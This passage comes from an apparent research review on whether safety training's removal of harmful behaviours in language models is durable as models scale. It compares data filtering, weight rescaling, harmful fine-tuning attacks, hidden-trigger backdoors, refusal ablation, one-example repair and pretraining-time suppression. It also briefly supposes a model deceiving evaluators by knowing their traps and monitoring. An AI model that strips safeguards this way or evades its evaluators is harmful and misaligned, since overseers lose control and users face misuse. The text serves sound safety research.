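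When a = 0, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the correct answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model then answers perfectly.

The weight a can be 0 without anything having been erased. Rosati and colleagues add a separate part to the model and train it only on harmless data. The weight a stays at 0 and the model never sees a harmful example, so the weights hold no information about the harmful data either, just as under perfect filtering. Recovery still takes one step and leaves the harmless part unchanged, because the input already contains what the task requires and the model lacks only the connection from input to output.

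A variant shows that zero information doesn't imply fast recovery either. Let the output be a × b × x. If a is 0 and b is 1, one step again gives a perfect model. If both are 0, the model's outputs are the same as before, but the slope with respect to each weight is 0, so gradient descent never moves.

The argument shows that a model's lack of information about a behavior does not, in general, guarantee that restoring the behavior will take more than one step. A guarantee would also need assumptions about how the model changes during fine-tuning. The argument does not show that filtering fails to slow attacks on real language models, and Rosati and colleagues say filtering and unlearning can still be useful.

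Rosati and colleagues also retested the models of O'Brien and colleagues. A transformer multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, as part of its computation. Doubling the weights that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys leaves every output unchanged but changes the effect of later training steps. They applied a rescaling of this kind, then fine-tuned the models on 1,173 biology questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 other questions.

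| Model | Rescaling | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | To speed up learning | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | To slow down learning | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that the filtered models' resistance is an artifact of how their weights are scaled, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions, but only about 60% of it on new questions, which are the better test of restored knowledge. They also never tried speeding up the unfiltered model. By their own argument, a guarantee has to hold for the fastest version an attacker can reach, so the fair comparison is between the fastest filtered and unfiltered models. Also, 293 steps on multiple-choice questions is a different attack from 10,000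 steps on specialist text.

The result matters for how researchers measure restoration cost. Rathi and Radford searched over learning rates, which does not cover rescalings, so the costs they measured could still be well above the minimum. If rescaling lowers the cost more at some model sizes than at others, it could also change the trend. Rosati and colleagues also rescaled a few much smaller networks, but on different tasks, and the only filtered model they tested has 6.9 billion parameters. Their exact account of rescaling applies to plain gradient descent, which Rathi and Radford did not use.

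### From knowledge to dispositions

So far, this section has covered only knowledge, such as medicine, biology or a language. Safety training mostly targets dispositions, such as complying with harmful requests or deceiving users. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much less well for dispositions. They tested models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, who had filtered harmful and toxic text out of the pretraining data. Those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could still bring out harmful answers.

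Their explanation is that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a disposition needs no particular facts. Rathi and Radford make a related point about vocabulary. A model trained without medical text can easily tell medical tokens from the rest because it has hardly seen them, but toxic text consists mostly of words the model has seen in harmless settings.

Deception is probably an extreme case. Novels, histories, court reports and accounts of negotiations are full of people who mislead one another, and predicting such text well requires tracking who knows what. Filtering out all of this text would remove much of what makes the model useful, so a useful model would still have general knowledge of how people deceive. Fine-tuning would only have to connect that knowledge to the model's own answers. This resembles the counterexample of Rosati and colleagues,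 in which the input already contains what the task requires. Emergent misalignment also suggests that a model can form a disposition from material absent from its fine-tuning data.

If so, a model trained on data filtered to exclude a disposition would need little training to learn it. Larger models might need even less, because they represent human behavior in more detail. Restoring the disposition after safety training might then take about as much training as teaching it to the filtered model. By the definition used here, the behavior would count as removed, even though a few examples could bring it back. The definition separates suppression from removal well only when the behavior takes a lot of training to learn.

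Compliance is similar, since answering a harmful request uses the same general skill as answering any other. Filtering can't remove that skill without ruining the model, but it can make the answers worse. When one of Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models was asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it explained both in terms of low temperatures. A model like this might comply with every dangerous request but give little useful help.

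Missing knowledge can make safe behavior easier to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-removal model then refused held-out medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

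Some dispositions also depend on knowledge to do serious harm. A model disposed to deceive its evaluators would do so more effectively if it knew how they set traps and monitor its reasoning. Rathi and Radford propose filtering out text on those subjects, along with stories in which AI systems misbehave. They expect their results to carry over but have not tested this. As with filtering biology, a model that came across a description of the test while working on a task could still use it, just as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues used the passages in their prompts.

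## What would a falling cost imply?

### Is safety training only a mask?

Some researchers believe that safety training masks the dispositions a model acquired in pretraining without changing them much. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) compares models with such added-on values to a pig wearing lipstick. A restoration cost that fell with size would not be enough to show that safety training is more superficial in larger models, because the cost would also fall if larger models learned everything faster.

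Suppose restoring a behavior takes 100 examples in a small model and 10 in a large one, while teaching it to comparable models that never had it takes 1,000 and 100. Restoration takes a tenth as many examples in the large model, but at both sizes it takes 10% as many as teaching does, so safety training went equally deep in both. The table compares this case with two others that start from the same small model.

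| What changes in the larger model | Examples to restore | Examples to teach afresh | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns everything faster | 100 falls to 10 | 1,000 falls to 100 | 10% at both sizes |
| Safety training leaves more of the behavior intact | 100 falls to 10 | 1,000 at both sizes | 10% falls to 1% |
| It learns faster, and safety training removes more | 100 falls to 50 | 1,000 falls to 100 | 10% rises to 50% |

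In the last case, restoring the behavior in the larger model takes half as many examples, even though safety training removed much more of it than in the smaller model. Someone who counted only restoration examples would wrongly conclude that safety training removed less from the larger model.

The mask claim doesn't need a trend with size, because a low relative cost at a single size shows that a model kept much of what the behavior requires. Lee and colleagues found such a low cost when a model that behaved as if it had never learned Korean quickly relearned it. A falling cost would add support only if the relative cost also fell. The relative cost appeared to fall in Rathi and Radford's medical models, but those were small and the experiment tested knowledge rather than dispositions.

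Once a model can learn any behavior from a few examples, restoring a suppressed behavior with a few examples no longer helps show whether safety training hid an old disposition or the model never had one. Suppose teaching a new behavior takes three examples. Restoring a suppressed one can then take one, two or three, which is 33%, 67% or 100% as many, and one badly chosen example could move the result from one of these values to the next. Models may already be close to this point for compliance with harmful requests.

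Experimenters can measure how far each training step moves the model instead of counting whole examples. Zhou did this for invented facts, comparing how much the log-odds of the right answer rose over the first 16 updates. The rise was 0.177 greater for facts the model had once learned than for control facts. Facts for which the model had learned a wrong answer to the same question showed no advantage over the control, so practice at answering the question does not seem to explain the result. An experiment on compliance would need a similar control, such as a model that had practised on the same kinds of request but had only ever refused them.

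Another approach, which requires no second model, is to divide the number of steps a model needs to recover a task by the number it first needed to learn it. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) uses this ratio for robot-control models. A pretrained model recovered a task in under 10% of the original steps, while a model without pretraining often needed as many steps as before, or more. However, the ratio also reflects general skills that the model gained in the meantime, which would make even an unfamiliar task quicker to learn.

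### Do tests on small models still hold?

Much of the research on safeguards uses models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are cheap to retrain many times. If restoration cost falls with size, results from these models will overstate how well a safeguard would hold up in a larger one. For a safeguard that withstands 1,000 harmful examples in a model with 8 billion parameters, the table shows how many it would withstand at 70 billion and at 2.8 trillion, the size of Kimi K3, for different values of the exponent b.

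| b | 70 billion | 2.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 581 | 231 |
| 0.5 | 338 | 53 |
| 1 | 114 | 3 |

At b = 0.5, the small-model result is three times too high for the next common size up and 19 times too high for the largest open models. Developers would then have to measure durability again for each generation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends new tests after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release. It does not list model size separately, but a larger model would usually involve at least one of these changes.

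A defense's effect can also differ between models of the same size, which is another reason to test again. *TamperBench* applied TAR, a training method meant to resist tampering, to three models of 8 billion parameters. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score of one from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

Developers rarely run such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning the model adversarially beforehand.

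If the cost is flat or falls as models grow, a safeguard that fails in a small model will also fail in a large one, so it doesn't need to be tested again. A safeguard that passes could still fail at a larger size and would need new tests. Most current safeguards already fail at 8 billion parameters, so a falling cost would change few of today's conclusions about them.

A developer can also avoid the question of how durable safeguards are by assuming that someone will remove them and measuring what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the adversarially fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. That conclusion doesn't depend on b, but it does assume that OpenAI fine-tuned the model about as effectively as a determined outsider could, which is hard to establish when the best training settings vary with model size.

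### Releasing weights and offering fine-tuning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Developers cannot recall published weights or make users install a corrected version. But its chapter on open-weight models does not report the cost of restoring suppressed behaviors by model size, and it lists the real-world effectiveness of tamper-resistance techniques as a gap in the evidence.

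Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome enough to deter people. They are unsure whether developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier, or whether larger, more sample-efficient models need more extensive filtering of their training data. They also call for research on how much data a model needs to learn dangerous skills from harmless text, and how this changes with scale.

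Nobody has established how high the cost must be to deter misuse, so the trend is hard to use in a release decision. The cost of undoing ordinary safety training is probably already too low to deter a motivated group at any model size, so a further fall would matter little. For safeguards that take millions of training tokens to undo, the value of b could determine whether they remain a barrier in the next generation of models.

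Removing safeguards can also become more dangerous as models grow, even if the cost of removing them stays flat. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate, before choosing a model's size, how much more dangerous it would be without its safeguards, and they cite evidence that this difference grows with scale. Dombrowski and colleagues measured such an increase in Llama and Qwen models, but they caution that two families are too few to establish a pattern and that none of their models had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. They also inferred dangerous knowledge from harmless questions, so their measure may overstate what a model can do. If larger models do have more dangerous knowledge, there is reason to be cautious about releasing them even if restoring suppressed behaviors doesn't get cheaper.

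Hardware requirements offer some protection against misuse of the largest models. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because fine-tuning and running them takes substantial computing power and expertise. But only one group has to remove the safeguards before others can download the result. If removing them costs $8,000, the ceiling extrapolated for Kimi K3 at b = 0, and 1,000 people use the modified model, the cost is $8 per user. Those users would still have to pay for hardware, and hosting platforms can take modified copies down, though takedowns deter casual users more than determined ones.

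Since release is irreversible, Tse and colleagues recommend considering intermediate steps, such as access for vetted researchers. Their example is GLM-5.3, which security partners evaluated in controlled settings before wider access began and the developer published the weights. A staged release gives the developer time to measure restoration cost on the actual model instead of extrapolating from a smaller one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the safety of open-weight models a research priority. It warns that these models currently lack effective safeguards against misuse, even as developers prepare to release models that may help with biological attacks.

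Keeping the weights private doesn't remove the problem if the developer sells fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The paper argues that restricting weights blocks only one route of attack and doesn't fix the more fundamental weakness.

The comparison understates what a host can do, because a host can inspect the training data, test the finished model and refuse to serve it. Inspecting the data would become less effective if restoring a behavior took fewer examples. Suppose a screening system catches 95% of harmful examples. A customer who needs 100 of them to get through would have to submit about 2,000, and the host would flag about 1,900. A customer who needs ten would trigger about 190 flags. One who needs a single example would trigger about 19, and would have a one in 20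 chance of getting it through unflagged on the first attempt. As the number of examples needed falls, hosts would have to rely more on testing the finished model.

### Does cheap repair make up for cheap restoration?

If larger models learn from fewer examples, they should also relearn good behavior from fewer examples. *Safety at One Shot* gives the most striking evidence that repair takes little training. The table shows the share of 330 harmful requests that each of three models complied with before tampering, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and after further training on one safe example.

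| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked when the harmful fine-tuning had installed a hidden trigger. With the trigger present, compliance fell from 82–93% to 0–18%, so whoever repairs a model does not need to know the trigger. A single safety example left performance on the customer's task almost unchanged, but adding more reduced it.

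To check whether size matters, the researchers repeated the repair on Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each corrupted with 100 harmful examples. At all three sizes, the training settled within ten passes over the single example. They also repaired GPT-4.1 after harmless fine-tuning on database queries had raised its compliance from zero to 12.4%. Training on ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts, returned compliance to zero.

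The count of one example doesn't include the work of finding it. The researchers used a selection procedure to choose it from 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. The choice matters because when they tried different examples on Llama 2 7B, general refusals cut compliance from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware cut it only to 16.4%.

The paper's explanation is that the weight changes needed for refusal lie in a small number of directions, which different safety examples largely share. In the four open models it analyzed, the top 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the squared magnitude of the weight change computed from one safety example. The paper proves that if the number of such directions stays small, the number of training steps needed does not depend on the number of parameters. It assumes that the number of directions stays small in large models, and supports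 this with measurements on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Quick repair of safeguards is most useful to a company that keeps the weights to itself. After each customer's fine-tuning run, the company can train the model on a safety example, which takes a minute or two of computing time for a 7-billion-parameter model, and test the result before serving it. If suppressed behaviors became easier to restore, that would do less damage in this setting, because whatever makes the safeguards easy to undo may also make them easy to put back.

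The person running a model with public weights decides whether to repair it. Repair can help someone who weakened the safeguards by accident, provided they notice the damage or repair their models routinely. Someone who removed the safeguards on purpose has no reason to restore them, and the developer can't do it for them. Easy repair therefore offsets easy restoration of suppressed behaviors for hosted models and for careful users of open ones, but it has no effect on deliberate misuse of published weights.

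Even a successful repair may not last. The compliance rates above come from tests run right after the safe example. A repaired model could lose its safeguards again as easily as before, just as bias kept returning in Zhao and colleagues' alternating experiments.

### Can safety training go deeper as models grow?

Several groups think the weakness comes from adding safety at the end of training, and that developers can avoid it by starting earlier. *From Model Training to Model Raising* proposes building values into pretraining. Experiments with this approach provide some evidence that early influences last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models whose pretraining text included positive accounts of AI systems stayed better aligned than a baseline, even after both had the same post-training, which included 150,000 safety conversations.

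Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether the benefit grows with scale. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, in the voice of an assistant judging the text against a written set of values. Some models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining and others only near the end. The researchers compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion.

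Starting early helped more at the larger scale. On moral dilemmas that offered a risky choice, its advantage over starting late grew from about 4 to 19 percentage points, and on hard questions about the written values it grew from about 7 to 14. Minder and colleagues conclude that small experiments may underestimate the benefit of such methods. But the amount of text rose fivefold while the number of parameters less than doubled, so most of the gain may come from longer pretraining. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, showed no similar growth.

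After further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry education, compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and starting early gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples kept compliance at about 2%. The early-start models still scored higher on values, although their scores fell too. Refusal ablation, the weight edit that Dombrowski and colleagues also tried, reduced jailbreak resistance more in the models trained with the comments than in the others. One possible reason is that a clearer representation of harmful behavior is easier for an attacker to target.

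These experiments measure how much good behavior survives, not how many examples it takes to undo it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured the latter at four model sizes, again with medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, from the pretraining text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The RMU models were also pretrained on filtered text, then went through unlearning.

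| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The cost of undoing suppression applied during pretraining rose 5.4-fold as the number of parameters rose ninefold, which puts b at about −0.76. With RMU applied after pretraining, the cost stayed almost flat. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, suppression during pretraining was three times as durable as filtering alone, and in their largest it was 20 times as durable. Tests on small models can therefore underestimate a safeguard's durability as well as overestimate it.

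A high relative cost also doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The suppressed model, with a relative cost of 20, took far longer to learn medicine than the filtered model, which had seen little medical text, so its training had made the subject harder to learn. The filtered model is an imperfect baseline, because the filter missed some medical content.

The trend is tentative because Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used a weaker suppression setting at the largest size. When tested on medical exam questions rather than on predicting medical text, the suppressed models lost their advantage over token-filtered ones by the end of a longer fine-tuning run. The method also needs a body of text that contains the unwanted material and little else. Such text is available for medicine but probably not for a disposition such as deception.

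Timing also affects the result. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that starting safety measures 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining often gave the most robust models, most clearly after harmless fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi also got more resistance from a late start, but at 521 million parameters an early start kept about 85% of that resistance and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. They suggest that larger models may separate medicine from neighboring subjects earlier in training, which would let developers suppress medicine without harming the other subjects.

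Even the largest fine-tuning run in the table takes little compute. Training a model of 1.03 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, about as many as the first section's example of restoring a behavior in a model of 8 billion parameters with 100 examples. If the trend continued to 70 billion parameters, far beyond the tested range, fine-tuning would take about 52 million tokens and a quarter of a petaflop-day. That is about 200 times the compute in the first section's example for a model of that size, but a small team could still do it if it could obtain the text.
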